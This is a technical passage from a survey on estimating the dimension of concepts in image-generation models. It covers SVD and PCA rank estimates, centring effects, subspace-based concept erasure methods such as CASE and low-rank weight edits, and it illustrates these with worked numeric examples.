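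Park replied that the plot did not include an estimate of the "joy" vector. With both vectors estimated, their cosine similarity was 0.22, a small positive value that would make sense if both words share a component for "emotion". Park and colleagues also added a control in which they shuffled the word vectors and estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the words. The real vectors stayed nearly perpendicular, while the shuffled ones did not. So the separation of presence from variety seems to be partly learned, at least in the last layer of these language models. The simplex shapes have no comparable support.

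Variety within a concept matters more for an image generator than for a classifier. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes earlier work on neural collapse, in which the last layer of a classifier moves each category toward one corner of a simplex. A classifier can still work without variety within a category because it only has to output a label, whereas a generator has to produce many different images of a riot from the same prompt.

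### How much the pictures for one prompt vary

In *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion*, Kvinge, Brown and Godfrey (2023) made an early attempt to measure variety in the model. They generated 5,000 images for each of four prompts, such as "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the results, which is the dimension of the manifold that contains them. The estimators use distances between neighbouring points. For example, in a cloud with many dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than its nearest.

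A final latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, but the latents for one prompt had an intrinsic dimension of only about 55 to 70 by one estimator and 65 to 85 by the other. These figures include everything that varied, such as the background and the camera angle, so they don't measure the dimension of a single concept.

The estimates also depended on where and when Kvinge and colleagues measured. In the latent, the dimension fell steadily during denoising. Near the middle of the denoiser, it fell and then rose again. It still rose when they held the denoiser's input fixed, and they traced the rise to the signal that encodes the current step. Part of the dimension measured there therefore came from that signal rather than from the images.

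Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, narrowed the question to a single word. They generate many images from one prompt, such as "A picture of a cat", and take them in pairs. They add noise to the first image and have the denoiser estimate the clean latent, f. Then they compute how the embedding of "cat" would have to change to bring f closer to the latent of the second image, z₂. This comes from the gradient

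g = 2Jᵀ(f − z₂)

where J describes how f responds to small changes in the embedding. If two images differ in a way that the word can't control, multiplying by Jᵀ removes that difference. After collecting 10,000 such gradients, they look for the main directions among them with principal component analysis (PCA), which is SVD after subtracting the mean.

Nobody knows how many dimensions the concept "cat" should have, so researchers first tested the method on a small model that they had trained on coloured shapes. Colour counts as three dimensions because red, green and blue vary separately.

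| Shape | What varies | True dimension | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Colour | 3 | 3 |
| Triangle | Colour, size | 4 | 4 |
| Circle | Colour, size, position | 6 | 8 |

The recovered subspaces covered between 94% and 97% of the true ones. The two extra dimensions for the circle were real properties of the model. Moving along them changed the image six to nine times as much as moving the same distance in random directions. Training had used only a nine-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional embedding space and had not constrained how the model responded to the rest. A trained model can therefore have more directions for a concept than its training data requires.

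Skierś and colleagues then applied the method to SDXL-DMD, a faster, distilled version of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Each of its word embeddings has 2,048 numbers. The researchers found 65 directions for "dog", 68 for "person", 74 for "monster", 77 for "cat" and 95 for "car". On a measure of visual difference, moving along the "cat" directions changed the picture more than three times as much as random moves of the same length.

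The exact counts are less reliable than the synthetic test may suggest. In that test, the number of dimensions came from a separate estimator. For SDXL-DMD, it is the number of PCA directions that each explain more than about 0.12% of the variance, so a different threshold would give a different number.

They also trained sparse autoencoders on the gradients, which produced between 1,425 and 1,880 active features per word. The number of features isn't the number of dimensions either, because with a larger autoencoder the count for "monster" rose from 1,497 to 9,228, and a 2,048-dimensional space has at most 2,048 independent directions.

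The number of dimensions also depends on the space in which they are measured. When Skierś and colleagues moved in straight lines between prompts in the text embeddings, the resulting images did not follow straight lines in CLIP's space. The main direction in CLIP's space explained only 34% of the variance, compared with 100% for a straight path. Much of the difference may be noise rather than a smooth curve, since consecutive steps had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 and independent noise alone would give about −0.5. Either way, a method such as SliderSpace, which takes its directions from CLIP embeddings of generated images, may find a different number of dimensions than one that uses the generator's own gradients.

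None of these counts is the number of directions that would have to be removed to erase a concept. Every image that Skierś and colleagues used for "dog" was meant to show a dog, so their method measures how pictures of dogs vary and can't identify the direction for whether a dog is present. Many of the 65 directions probably describe pose, fur colour or lighting, which also vary in pictures of cats. Erasing "dog" would require removing only the directions specific to dogs, and there may be far fewer of those.

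### Assumptions that real prompts break

The limit of k − 1 holds only under conditions that real prompts often violate, and most of these violations can raise the measured dimension above the limit.

Concepts often interact. Male deer usually have antlers and men do not, so no part of an image shows "male" independently of the species. As the theory predicts, Concept Algebra failed when Wang and colleagues computed the direction for sex from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", and it did not make the nurse in a portrait male. Blood may pose a similar problem, since it looks different in cartoons and photographs.

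Prompts that seem to differ in only one respect may also differ in others. The prompt "a nurse" tends to produce images with a hospital in the background, and Zeng and colleagues' vector for French also encoded gender. If these extra differences vary from pair to pair, SVD counts them as additional dimensions of the concept.

The low limit for style holds only if colour, stroke and texture affect separate parts of the image. But thick strokes leave a visible texture, and a style made of small dots of pure colour ties the stroke to the palette. If the attributes interacted completely, the limit in the earlier example would rise from 9 back to 59.

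Many concepts also have no definite list of alternatives. Violence ranges from a scratch to a massacre, and any way of dividing that range into categories is arbitrary. If the range is continuous, k is infinite and the rule sets no limit on the dimension. The true dimension might still be low, because increasing violence could follow a single direction.

Finally, Wang and colleagues assume that the model has learned the true distribution of images and that the concept stays independent at every level of noise. The circle with two extra dimensions shows that even a small model trained on simple shapes can fail to learn the true distribution. Independence is doubtful early in denoising, when the latent contains little more than a rough layout. For their style edits, Wang and colleagues used only the original prompt during the first 20% of the steps because this preserved the content better.

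## How is a concept's rank estimated from contrastive prompts, and what can go wrong?

Theory gives at most an upper limit on a concept's dimension, so researchers have to measure the actual dimension in a trained model. They usually report the rank of a matrix of representations. This rank depends on how they build the matrix as well as on the concept.

### From prompt pairs to a number

The recipe starts from the same N differences between paired representations as a steering vector does. Instead of averaging them, researchers stack them as the rows of a matrix and apply SVD. With the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on in order from largest to smallest, the estimated rank is the smallest k for which

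(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_N²) ≥ τ

The threshold τ is often 0.95 or 0.99.

*CleanVideo* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) states this recipe as a theorem about video generators. It takes each difference at a single noisy latent and a single denoising step, so that only the prompt changes. If each prompt had its own run, the latents would soon diverge even from the same starting noise, and the differences at later steps would include layout changes that have little to do with the concept.

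The theorem also limits the rank, at least for a simplified, linear version of the network. With H attention heads, d_h numbers per head and L cross-attention layers, the differences span at most 2·H·d_h·L dimensions. For one layer with 16 heads of 64 numbers, that is 2,048. This limit is too high to distinguish a simple concept from a complicated one. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that how quickly the singular values fall depends on the concept and the model.

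Liao and colleagues state that the threshold bounds the part of every difference that lies outside the subspace, but their proof bounds only the average. Suppose 19 of 20 pairs differ by (1, 0) and the last pair differs by (0, 1). The first direction accounts for exactly 95% of their total squared length, so a 95% threshold keeps only that direction, and the last pair's difference lies completely outside the subspace. If that pair represents a rare form of the concept, an edit based on this subspace would leave the rare form unchanged.

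### The same data can have rank one or two

Some researchers centre the differences first, subtracting the average row as PCA does, and others don't. The choice can change both the rank and the directions. Take four pairs whose differences have a large part in common:

| | Difference | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (10, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (10, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Pair 3 | (10, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
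| Pair 4 | (10, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

Without centring, the squared singular values are 400, 2 and 2. The direction (1, 0, 0) accounts for 99% of the total, so a 95% threshold gives a rank of one. With centring, the squared singular values are 2, 2 and 0. The directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each account for half the total, so the same threshold gives a rank of two.

The two subspaces have no direction in common. Projecting out (1, 0, 0) removes what the four pairs share and leaves only the small variations between them. Projecting out the two centred directions turns every difference into (10, 0, 0), so nearly all of the concept survives. In the violence example, the uncentred direction corresponds to whether violence is present, and the centred directions correspond to how it varies.

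Statisticians know this effect well. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) shows that without centring, the leading direction tends to line up with the mean. According to *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023), SVD on uncentred data recovers the leading centred direction only if that direction is parallel to the mean. In the example, that direction is perpendicular to the mean, so SVD on the uncentred data does not recover it.

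Centring also hides how small the variation is. If the 1s in the table were 0.01, the two centred directions would still each account for half of the variation, and the rank would still be two. Real noise points in many directions, so a concept that is one direction plus a little noise could have a centred rank of ten or more. To rule this out, a researcher has to report the length of the mean difference alongside the typical deviation from it.

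### One hundred directions from five pairs

In *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025) edited the weights of Open-Sora, a video generator, using five prompt pairs for each unwanted category. The prompts in each nudity pair differ only in the word "naked". They report their best results with a subspace of 100 dimensions, a number that a reader could mistake for the dimension of nudity.

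The average of the five differences is a steering vector, r, which they call a refusal vector. Since r may also contain harmless content, such as "woman", they filter it through a subspace. If the columns of U_k are the subspace's k directions, the filtered vector is

r* = U_kU_kᵀr

They tried two ways of choosing the subspace. One is ordinary PCA on the five differences. The other is contrastive PCA, which *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) introduced as a way to find directions that vary a lot in one set of data and little in another. With C_r as the covariance of the differences and C_e as the covariance of the activations for neutral prompts, it takes the leading eigenvectors of

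C = C_r − αC_e

A larger α pushes the result further from the directions in which neutral content varies. Facchiano and colleagues set α to 1 and used about 1,000 neutral prompts generated with a GPT model.

They tested the edits on the pornography prompts of T2VSafetyBench, a safety benchmark for video generators. They used the language model GPT-4o to judge the frames and combined its answers into one verdict per video.

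| Edit | Unsafe videos |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| Plain refusal vector | 18.0% |
| Filtered with PCA | 16.9% |
| Filtered with contrastive PCA | 13.4% |

The plain average accounted for most of the improvement. PCA improved on it by only 1.1 percentage points, which may be noise. When Facchiano and colleagues tested contrastive PCA with five different sets of neutral prompts on a subset of the benchmark, the results ranged from 17.5% to 19.3%, a difference of 1.8 points. The gain from contrastive PCA is more convincing because it still beat PCA when α was changed to 0.5 (15.1%) or 1.5 (14.7%).

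Performance peaked with a subspace of dimension k = 100. But 100 can't be the dimension of nudity, because five centred differences, like five centred alternatives, span at most four dimensions for any concept.

Adding neutral prompts doesn't raise this limit. In any direction perpendicular to those four dimensions, C_r contributes nothing and −αC_e contributes zero or less, so C has at most four positive eigenvalues. In at least 96 of the 100 directions, therefore, the nudity differences vary no more than the neutral prompts do once the neutral prompts' variation is weighted by α.

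Some of these directions may even be ones that contrastive PCA is meant to exclude. Facchiano and colleagues describe applying SVD to C, which ranks directions by the absolute value of their eigenvalues. If their code follows the formula literally, a direction in which neutral content varies strongly has a large negative eigenvalue and ranks near the top.

The weight edit itself removes only one direction. If W is the weight matrix that receives the filtered activations, the new matrix is

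W̃ = W(I − λ·r*r*ᵀ / ‖r*‖²)

The matrix r*r*ᵀ has rank one for every value of k. At λ = 1, the chosen setting, the edit projects one direction out of the layer's input. The value of k affects which direction is removed, but the edit never removes 100 directions.

Centring may also explain why k had to be so large. The vector r is the mean of the differences, while the PCA subspace contains only deviations from that mean. In the four-pair example above, r is (10, 0, 0) and its projection onto the centred subspace is zero, so the filter would leave nothing to remove. In real data, a small subspace probably keeps some of r, and each added direction restores more, until the subspace fills the whole space and r* equals r. The peak at 100 might then be where the filter has restored most of the useful part of r but still excludes some harmless content.

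The experiment is therefore evidence about single directions. Removing one well-chosen direction at each edited layer eliminated about 70% of the unsafe videos. The 13.4% of all videos still judged unsafe could be due to other directions that encode the same concept, a slight error in the removed direction, or mistakes by the judge.

### CASE, a subspace from activations

Most methods that remove a subspace take it from text embeddings. Moon and colleagues found that a subspace taken from activations captures far more new phrasings of a concept, and they built their erasure method, CASE, on that finding. Their comparison is one of the better controlled tests of where to look for a concept, because both subspaces use the same 95% threshold and the same six prompts, such as "painting by Van Gogh" and "style of Van Gogh".

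The activations came from running Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each prompt with ten starting noises and ten denoising steps. Averaging each cross-attention layer's output over all image positions gave 600 vectors per layer. The text embeddings gave one vector per prompt. The classifier in each subspace learned to separate the target concept from nine similar ones. The table gives its recall, the share of new prompts for the target that it recognised.

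| Subspace | Artists | Characters | Celebrities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings, 6 vectors | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.093 | 0.120 |
| Activations, 6 vectors | 0.580 | 0.675 | 0.674 | 0.643 |
| Activations, 600 vectors | 0.588 | 0.688 | 0.700 | 0.658 |

The middle row shows that the advantage of activations isn't just due to their greater number. Six vectors span at most six dimensions, yet their subspace worked almost as well as the one from 600 vectors, so any directions beyond the sixth add very little to this kind of detection.

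Recall can mislead, since a classifier that answered "Van Gogh" to every prompt would score 1.0. An erasure experiment supports the same conclusion without this problem. When Moon and colleagues used activations in their edit, the target still appeared in 13.9% of images, compared with 39.2% when they used text embeddings. Similar concepts survived about equally well in both cases.

### How CASE keeps similar concepts

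CASE builds one subspace from prompts for the concept to forget and another from 54 prompts for nine similar concepts to retain. If P_F and P_R are the projections onto these subspaces, the edit multiplies the key and value weights of each cross-attention layer by

E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

First, I − P_R removes the part of a vector that lies in the retained concepts' subspace. P_F then projects the remainder onto the target's subspace, and the edit subtracts the result. A vector that lies entirely in the retained subspace is therefore unchanged.

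Suppose the target direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the retained direction is (1, 0). Applying I − P_R to the target gives (0, 0.8), whose projection onto the target direction is (0.384, 0.512). Subtracting this projection from the target leaves (0.216, 0.288), which is 36% of the original. In general, with one direction on each side and a cosine similarity of c between them, a fraction c² of the target remains, so protecting a concept more similar to the target means erasing less of the target.

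Editing the value weights follows from the method because a cross-attention output is a weighted average of values, so the subspace and the values share the same coordinates. Keys have different coordinates, in which a subspace found among values has no obvious meaning. It would be useful to know how well CASE works when it edits only the values.

Moon and colleagues tested CASE on ten concepts from the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, with 10,000 varied prompts per target. Each cell of the table gives the share of images in which a detector still found the target, then a score for similar concepts that should remain. CURE removes a subspace of text embeddings with the same kind of operator. AdaVD is another erasure method, and Receler trains small extra modules inside the model.

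| | Styles | Characters | Celebrities | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.655 / 0.636 | 0.855 / 0.663 | 0.685 / 0.621 | 0.377 / 0.609 |
| CASE | 0.207 / 0.601 | 0.077 / 0.598 | 0.102 / 0.607 | 0.016 / 0.402 |
| CURE | 0.427 / 0.587 | 0.463 / 0.583 | 0.482 / 0.589 | 0.263 / 0.574 |
| UCE | 0.372 / 0.140 | 0.011 / 0.482 | 0.002 / 0.474 | 0.196 / 0.571 |
| AdaVD | 0.347 / 0.637 | 0.037 / 0.667 | 0.000 / 0.606 | 0.382 / 0.593 |
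| MACE | 0.189 / 0.454 | 0.029 / 0.337 | 0.001 / 0.341 | 0.060 / 0.133 |
| Receler | 0.033 / 0.287 | 0.006 / 0.152 | 0.020 / 0.399 | 0.149 / 0.327 |

The comparison between CASE and CURE is the most informative because they differ mainly in where the subspace comes from. CASE removes far more of the target than CURE in every category and keeps slightly more of the similar styles, characters and celebrities. AdaVD does better than CASE on characters and celebrities, but it fails on nudity. It also does worse on the Ring-A-Bell stress test, where its average scores range from 0.341 to 0.701 across the four categories, compared with 0.027 to 0.174 for CASE (lower is better).

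Moon and colleagues used a different set-up for nudity, with 50 prompts from I2P and no retained concepts, because a prompt such as "a photo of nudity" doesn't reliably produce it. The operator then reduces to I − P_F, which removes everything in the subspace, including whatever else the 50 prompts have in common, such as people. This probably accounts for much of the fall in the second score from 0.609 to 0.402.

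### What a 95% subspace contains

Unlike the usual method, CASE stacks the activations for the target prompts themselves. Moon and colleagues don't describe subtracting a partner prompt's activations or centring the data. A layer's activations usually share a large component across prompts, so the leading direction probably reflects that component more than Van Gogh. The retained subspace should contain nearly the same direction, so the operator would protect it.

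This makes the number of directions hard to interpret, and Moon and colleagues don't report how many the 95% threshold keeps in any layer or for any concept. If the common part accounted for 90% of the total, the subspace could meet the threshold while capturing only half of what is specific to the target. The good erasure results suggest that the subspaces contain more than the common part, since otherwise the operator would cancel most of its own edit.

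In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) count the directions needed to represent the singer Ariana Grande in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ran 500 samples of prompts that mention her and gave more weight to prompts whose CLIP embedding is closer to that of her name. Then they applied PCA to the activations at all image positions. They needed 6 to 12 directions, averaging 8.86, to cover 99% of the weighted variance in each of seven cross-attention layers. The layers have 640 or 1,280 dimensions, so each subspace has less than 2% as many dimensions as its layer.

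Because all the prompts are about her, the roughly nine dimensions describe how her pictures differ from one another and how a face differs from the background within a picture, not how many dimensions her identity has. PCA also subtracts the mean, which removes anything that stays the same in every picture of her, perhaps including part of her identity. Gong and colleagues caution that the counts show that the activations are compact, but not that the directions are specific to the target. Pictures of an unknown woman might need the same number of directions.

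### Choices that move the estimate

Like centring, the number of pairs affects the estimated rank, because N differences span at most N dimensions. If the differences are equal in length and perpendicular to one another, a 95% threshold keeps 19 directions for 20 pairs and 95 for 100 pairs. An estimate that keeps rising as a researcher adds pairs therefore reflects the number of pairs, and it becomes informative about the concept only once it levels off.

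Adding more pairs helps little if they all express the concept in the same way. The nudity pairs used by Facchiano and colleagues all rely on the word "naked", so a low rank could simply reflect how the model encodes that word. Their trademark pairs cover brands as different as Apple, Coca-Cola and Gucci, and Facchiano and colleagues describe this category as consisting of several narrow directions. The edit was less effective for trademarks, reducing the share of videos with a violation from 73.0% to 33.0%.

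More varied prompts can also have different effects depending on whether the subspace is estimated from text embeddings or activations. To remove Pikachu, Moon and colleagues replaced their six short prompts with 50 natural descriptions. With text embeddings, the share of images showing Pikachu fell from 25.1% to 16.3%, but the score for similar characters also fell, from 0.520 to 0.441. With activations, the share hardly changed and the score for similar characters rose from 0.531 to 0.607. Longer prompts mention many things besides Pikachu, and these seem to get mixed into the text-embedding subspace.

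Retained prompts have the opposite effect. Without any, both versions of the edit strongly suppressed Pikachu but badly damaged other characters. With 180, Pikachu reappeared in 55.9% of images when text embeddings were edited and in 22.1% when activations were edited. Protecting more concepts leaves fewer directions that belong only to the target.

The choice of threshold can change the estimated rank severalfold. In an example from *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026), the matrix represents a broader category that should be preserved when a narrower one is erased. One direction preserves 89.79% of the matrix, three preserve 98.01% and five preserve 98.53%. A threshold of 85% gives a rank of one, 98% gives at most three, and 98.5% gives four or five. Using three directions instead of one improved the broader category's CLIP score from 25.43 to 26.10, but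 using five improved it only to 26.21.

The estimated rank also varies between layers of the same network. For Ariana Grande, it ranges from 6 in one of the wider layers to 12 in one of the narrower ones. Even with everything else held fixed, a single figure for the whole model has to be an average or a maximum over layers.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine image positions. Averaging over all positions dilutes a concept that occupies a small part of the image, so a face that fills a tenth of the image contributes only a tenth of its difference to the average. Treating every position as a separate row avoids this, but the rows then also vary with location, and the estimated rank rises if the concept affects the centre of an object differently from its edge.

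Pooling over denoising steps raises a similar problem. If a concept's direction turns as the image forms, pooled data will show several directions even though there is only one at any given step. But using a single step can miss the concept altogether, as a comparison in CASE demonstrates:

| Starting noises | Denoising steps | Vectors per layer | Target still found | Similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
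| 10 | 1 | 60 | 0.741 | 0.655 |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 0.088 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 10 | 600 | 0.139 | 0.606 |

The first two rows use the same prompts and the same number of vectors, yet one edit has practically no effect and the other removes almost the whole target. With only one starting noise, the subspace probably includes features of the particular pictures generated from that noise. This would explain why the edit removes more of the target and does more damage to similar concepts.

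### What a sound estimate would report

To judge a rank estimate, a reader needs all the singular values, for both centred and uncentred data, as well as the layer, the denoising steps and the pooling method. An estimated rank of five is more convincing if the sixth singular value is close to zero than if it is almost as large as the fifth.

The estimate should also come with a test on new prompts. If P is the projection onto the estimated subspace and d₁, d₂ and so on are differences from pairs that played no part in finding it, the relevant figure is

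(‖Pd₁‖² + ‖Pd₂‖² + …) / (‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖² + …)

This share always reaches 100% on the original pairs once there are as many directions as pairs, but it reaches 100% on new pairs only if they differ in the same ways as the original ones. A researcher can add directions one at a time and stop when the share for new pairs no longer rises noticeably. If it levels off at 60%, the remaining 40% is either noise or a part of the concept that the original pairs missed, and more varied pairs should help show which.

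The share needs a baseline, because any subspace captures some of a vector's squared length. Gong and colleagues derive one for random data. If a vector is equally likely to point in any direction, a subspace with K of the C available dimensions captures K/C of its squared length on average. For 8 directions out of 1,280, that is 0.6%. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so this baseline is too easy to beat, and Gong and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to hold for real features.

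A stricter baseline applies the same recipe to random pairs of unrelated harmless prompts, such as "a dog on a beach" and "a red car". Pairs that add an umbrella or a hat to an otherwise identical scene would be stricter still, because they differ from the concept pairs only in the concept. If those pairs give the same rank as the nudity pairs, the rank is weak evidence about nudity in particular. And if the nudity subspace captures umbrella differences as well as it captures new nudity differences, it consists mostly of directions along which any prompt change moves the activations.

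Repeating the estimate with different samples of pairs would show how stable it is. Facchiano and colleagues did something similar by redrawing the neutral prompts, but they compared the share of unsafe videos rather than the subspaces, and that share can be similar even when the subspaces are quite different.

For the same reason, erasure success alone is a poor check. In an experiment on nudity, Gong and colleagues replaced their weighted PCA with standard PCA, which gives a different subspace. Both versions left 0.0% nudity, but the standard version damaged everyday images more, with an FID of 25.69 compared with 19.27 for the weighted version.

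## What do low-rank weight edits reveal about a concept's dimension?

The number of directions counted in a matrix of representations depends heavily on the prompts, the layer and the threshold. Another approach is to edit the model's weights, limit the rank of the edit and test whether it still controls the concept. However, the rank of a weight change and the dimension of a concept are different quantities, so even if a rank-one edit can make people look older or stop the model from drawing Snoopy, that does not show that age or Snoopy is one-dimensional.

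### What the rank of a LoRA limits

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a layer's original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a trained matrix to it:

ΔW = BA

Developers first used LoRA to adapt large language models efficiently. It adds an update, ΔW = BA, to a layer's weight matrix. If the layer turns k numbers into d numbers, A has r rows of length k and B has r columns of length d, so the rank of ΔW can't exceed r. A matrix that turns 768 numbers into 1,280 has 983,040 entries, but at rank one A and B together have 2,048.

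With r = 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For an input x, the edit adds

ΔWx = (a·x)b

to the layer's output. Take a = (0, 1, 0) and b = (2, −1). For the input (5, 3, 7), the dot product is 3, so the edit adds (6, −3). For (9, 3, 1) it adds the same (6, −3), because only the second number counts, and for (5, 0, 7) it adds nothing.

A rank-r edit can therefore depend on at most r numbers computed from the input, and it has no effect on inputs perpendicular to all the rows of A. Whatever it adds to the output is a combination of the r columns of B.

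Projecting a unit direction u out of a layer's input, as in the video edit by Facchiano and colleagues, is the special case with a = u and b = −Wu. A trained LoRA is less constrained because training can set a and b independently.

### The case for one dimension

A rank-one edit depends on one number and adds one vector, so it should miss most of a concept that occupies three independent directions. If such an edit does strengthen, weaken or remove a concept, the argument goes, one direction must have been enough.

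Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, came close to this view when they wrote that low-rank training "identifies the minimal concept subspace". A slider is a LoRA with a multiplier α, so the edited weights are W + αΔW and a user can turn the concept up or down. To train a slider for age, they adjust A and B until the model's noise prediction for "person" approaches

ε(person) + η Σ_p [ε(old person, p) − ε(young person, p)]

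where η sets the strength and p runs over attributes to preserve, such as race names. Each bracket is a contrastive difference at one noisy latent. Training thus compresses many such differences, from different latents and steps, into one fixed weight change.

The age slider was tested on 2,500 images, then tested again without the preserved attributes and without the limit on rank. LPIPS measures how different the edited image looks from the original.

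| | Full method | No preserved attributes | No rank limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in CLIP score for the edit | 3.93 | 3.39 | 3.18 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Share with changed race or gender | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Limiting the rank clearly helped, but limiting an edit's capacity can reduce side effects whether or not the rank matches the dimension of age. The comparison was also only between a low rank and no limit. For race and gender, the rank mattered less than the list of attributes to preserve.

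*One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) introduces SPM, an adapter that passes a single number from its input side to its output side, so the weight change at each edited layer has rank one, the lowest rank a change can have. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an SPM trained only on the word "nudity" reduced nudity on the I2P prompts by 85.3%. Another, trained to erase Van Gogh's style, lowered the CLIP score for Van Gogh from 74.01 to 51.80, while Picasso's score fell only from 70.16 to 68.96.

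The researchers also tested whether a higher rank would erase Mickey Mouse better. In the table, "classed as erased" is the share of images that CLIP matches to a stand-in prompt instead of to Mickey. The last two columns measure damage to other concepts, using FID against the unedited model's images.

| Rank per layer | CLIP score for Mickey | Classed as erased | FID, Snoopy | FID, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
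| Unedited | 71.94 | 2.5% | – | – |
| 1 | 63.04 | 13.5% | 31.28 | 7.40 |
| 2 | 61.96 | 15.3% | 32.08 | 8.43 |
| 4 | 62.70 | 14.9% | 31.21 | 7.53 |
| 8 | 62.01 | 16.6% | 32.04 | 7.96 |
| 1, no safeguards | 45.68 | 78.9% | 103.50 | 37.80 |

Raising the rank of the edit from 1 to 8 hardly changes how well it removes the concept or how much it damages the model. The comparison is unusually fair because a higher rank could not do better simply by disturbing the model more. It is probably the best evidence for the argument from rank.

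The last row shows that SPM's two safeguards were limiting removal. One is a training term that keeps the predictions for other concepts close to the original, and the other is a gate that weakens the adapter on unrelated prompts. Without them, the rank-one edit has a far larger effect on both Mickey and other concepts. The researchers attribute part of the lower Mickey score in that row to changes in the background, so the 78.9% overstates the improvement in removing the character.

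Mickey is also an easy case because he looks much the same in every picture. We would expect the concept to need fewer directions than violence or an artist's style. A flat result would be more surprising for a concept that takes many different forms.

### The best rank depends on the concept

In *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the suitable rank varies by concept. In their theory, concepts form a hierarchy in which, for example, a dog's breed influences the shape of its eyes. Concepts at different levels should then need edits of different complexity. To test this, they trained sliders of rank 2, 4 and 8 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and applied each at five strengths.

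Kong and colleagues found that rank 2 was enough for bright weather, and that higher ranks also altered the background. For "castle", the best fixed setting was rank 4 at strength 3. They then learned the rank during training. They multiplied each inner dimension of the LoRA by a trainable number and penalised nonzero values, so the number of dimensions kept could vary by layer. This method matched or beat the best fixed setting across the concepts they tested.

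The rank-2 result for bright weather does not show that the concept has two dimensions, because Kong and colleagues tried no lower rank, and rank 1 might have worked as well. The rank also applies to the weight change in each edited layer, and these changes can differ between layers. With about 20 images per setting, small differences between ranks could be chance. However, the changes to the background suggest that a LoRA uses all of its available rank, even when the concept needs less.

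In ordinary LoRA training, the loss falls whenever the edit fits the training examples more closely, so dimensions the concept doesn't need tend to fill up with details of those examples. Borse, Kadambi and colleagues (2024) found in *FouRA* that LoRAs for artistic styles tended to produce near-copies of their training pictures, and that the problem was worse with higher ranks and smaller training sets. One set, for a "blue fire" style, had only 54 images.

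They also trained rank-8 age sliders on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using prompt pairs for 20 attributes that covered different genders and races. At strengths of about 4 and above, the sliders still changed people's gender and race as well as their age. Some of the eight dimensions may encode gender and race, or the direction for age may overlap with them. Repeating the test with a rank-one slider would help decide between these explanations. If that slider still changed gender and race when it changed age by the same amount, the extra dimensions could not be the cause.

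Setting α = 4 makes the weight change four times as large as at α = 1, but the network is nonlinear, so the image may not change in proportion. A slider that appears to change only the intended attribute at low strength can still affect others at high strength.

The number of dimensions in use can even vary within one adapter. Borse and colleagues propose FouRA, an alternative to LoRA that applies the low-rank change after a Fourier transform and has gates that switch off individual dimensions depending on the input. On average, more dimensions stayed active in the high-resolution layers than in the low-resolution ones, and the number fell as denoising went on.

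Checking the singular values would reveal much of the rank that a weight edit ΔW doesn't need. If they are 10, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the edit has rank four, but the first direction accounts for 99.7% of the sum of their squares. A researcher can delete the three small components and generate the same pictures again. If nothing important changes, the edit effectively has rank one at that layer. But the singular values also depend on the training method. Borse and colleagues found that, in the last layer of the denoiser, they were more concentrated for FouRA than for an ordinary LoRA.

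### How rank-one edits add up

A simple concept can look complicated if the edit has more rank than it needs. A complicated concept can also look simple, because most methods edit many layers at once and the limit on rank applies to each layer separately.

Suppose the earlier concept, with its two unrelated forms (4, 0) and (0, 4), goes through a network with two layers that both pass their input on unchanged. A rank-one edit to the first layer, ΔW₁ = −(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ, sets the first number to zero. Another rank-one edit to the second layer, ΔW₂ = −(0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ, sets the second number to zero.

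| | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second form | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |

Together, the rank-one edits remove a two-dimensional concept. In general, rank-one edits in L layers can remove up to L dimensions, even in a linear network.

With a nonlinear step, a single rank-one edit can produce several different changes. In this example, the edit changes only the first layer, and the second layer replaces every negative number with zero, as the common ReLU function does. The first layer's unedited output is (2, −5) for one form of the concept and (−5, 2) for the other. Both inputs have the same dot product with a, so the edit adds (−2, −2) to each output.

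| | Final output before the edit | Layer 1 after the edit | Final output after the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First form | (2, 0) | (0, −7) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Second form | (0, 2) | (−7, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −2) |

The edit adds the same vector both times, but the final changes are perpendicular. The number of directions an edit adds at one layer is therefore not an upper limit on the number of ways the picture can change.

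The numbers are much larger in a real model. The 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 contain 32 key and value matrices, which all receive the same word vectors. Rank-one edits to all of them can therefore respond to up to 32 different directions in the text embeddings, and rank-4 edits to up to 128. The edits also act at every denoising step, so each step after the first starts from a latent they have already changed and can change it further.

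A rank-one edit in a single layer is more informative. If it suppresses all forms of a concept, then one number computed at that layer is enough to trigger the edit, and a change along one direction is enough to suppress every form. In the earlier violence example, this would be evidence that the presence of violence has one direction at that layer, but it would give little evidence about how many dimensions represent the variety of violence.

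### Breaking the link between a word and its pictures

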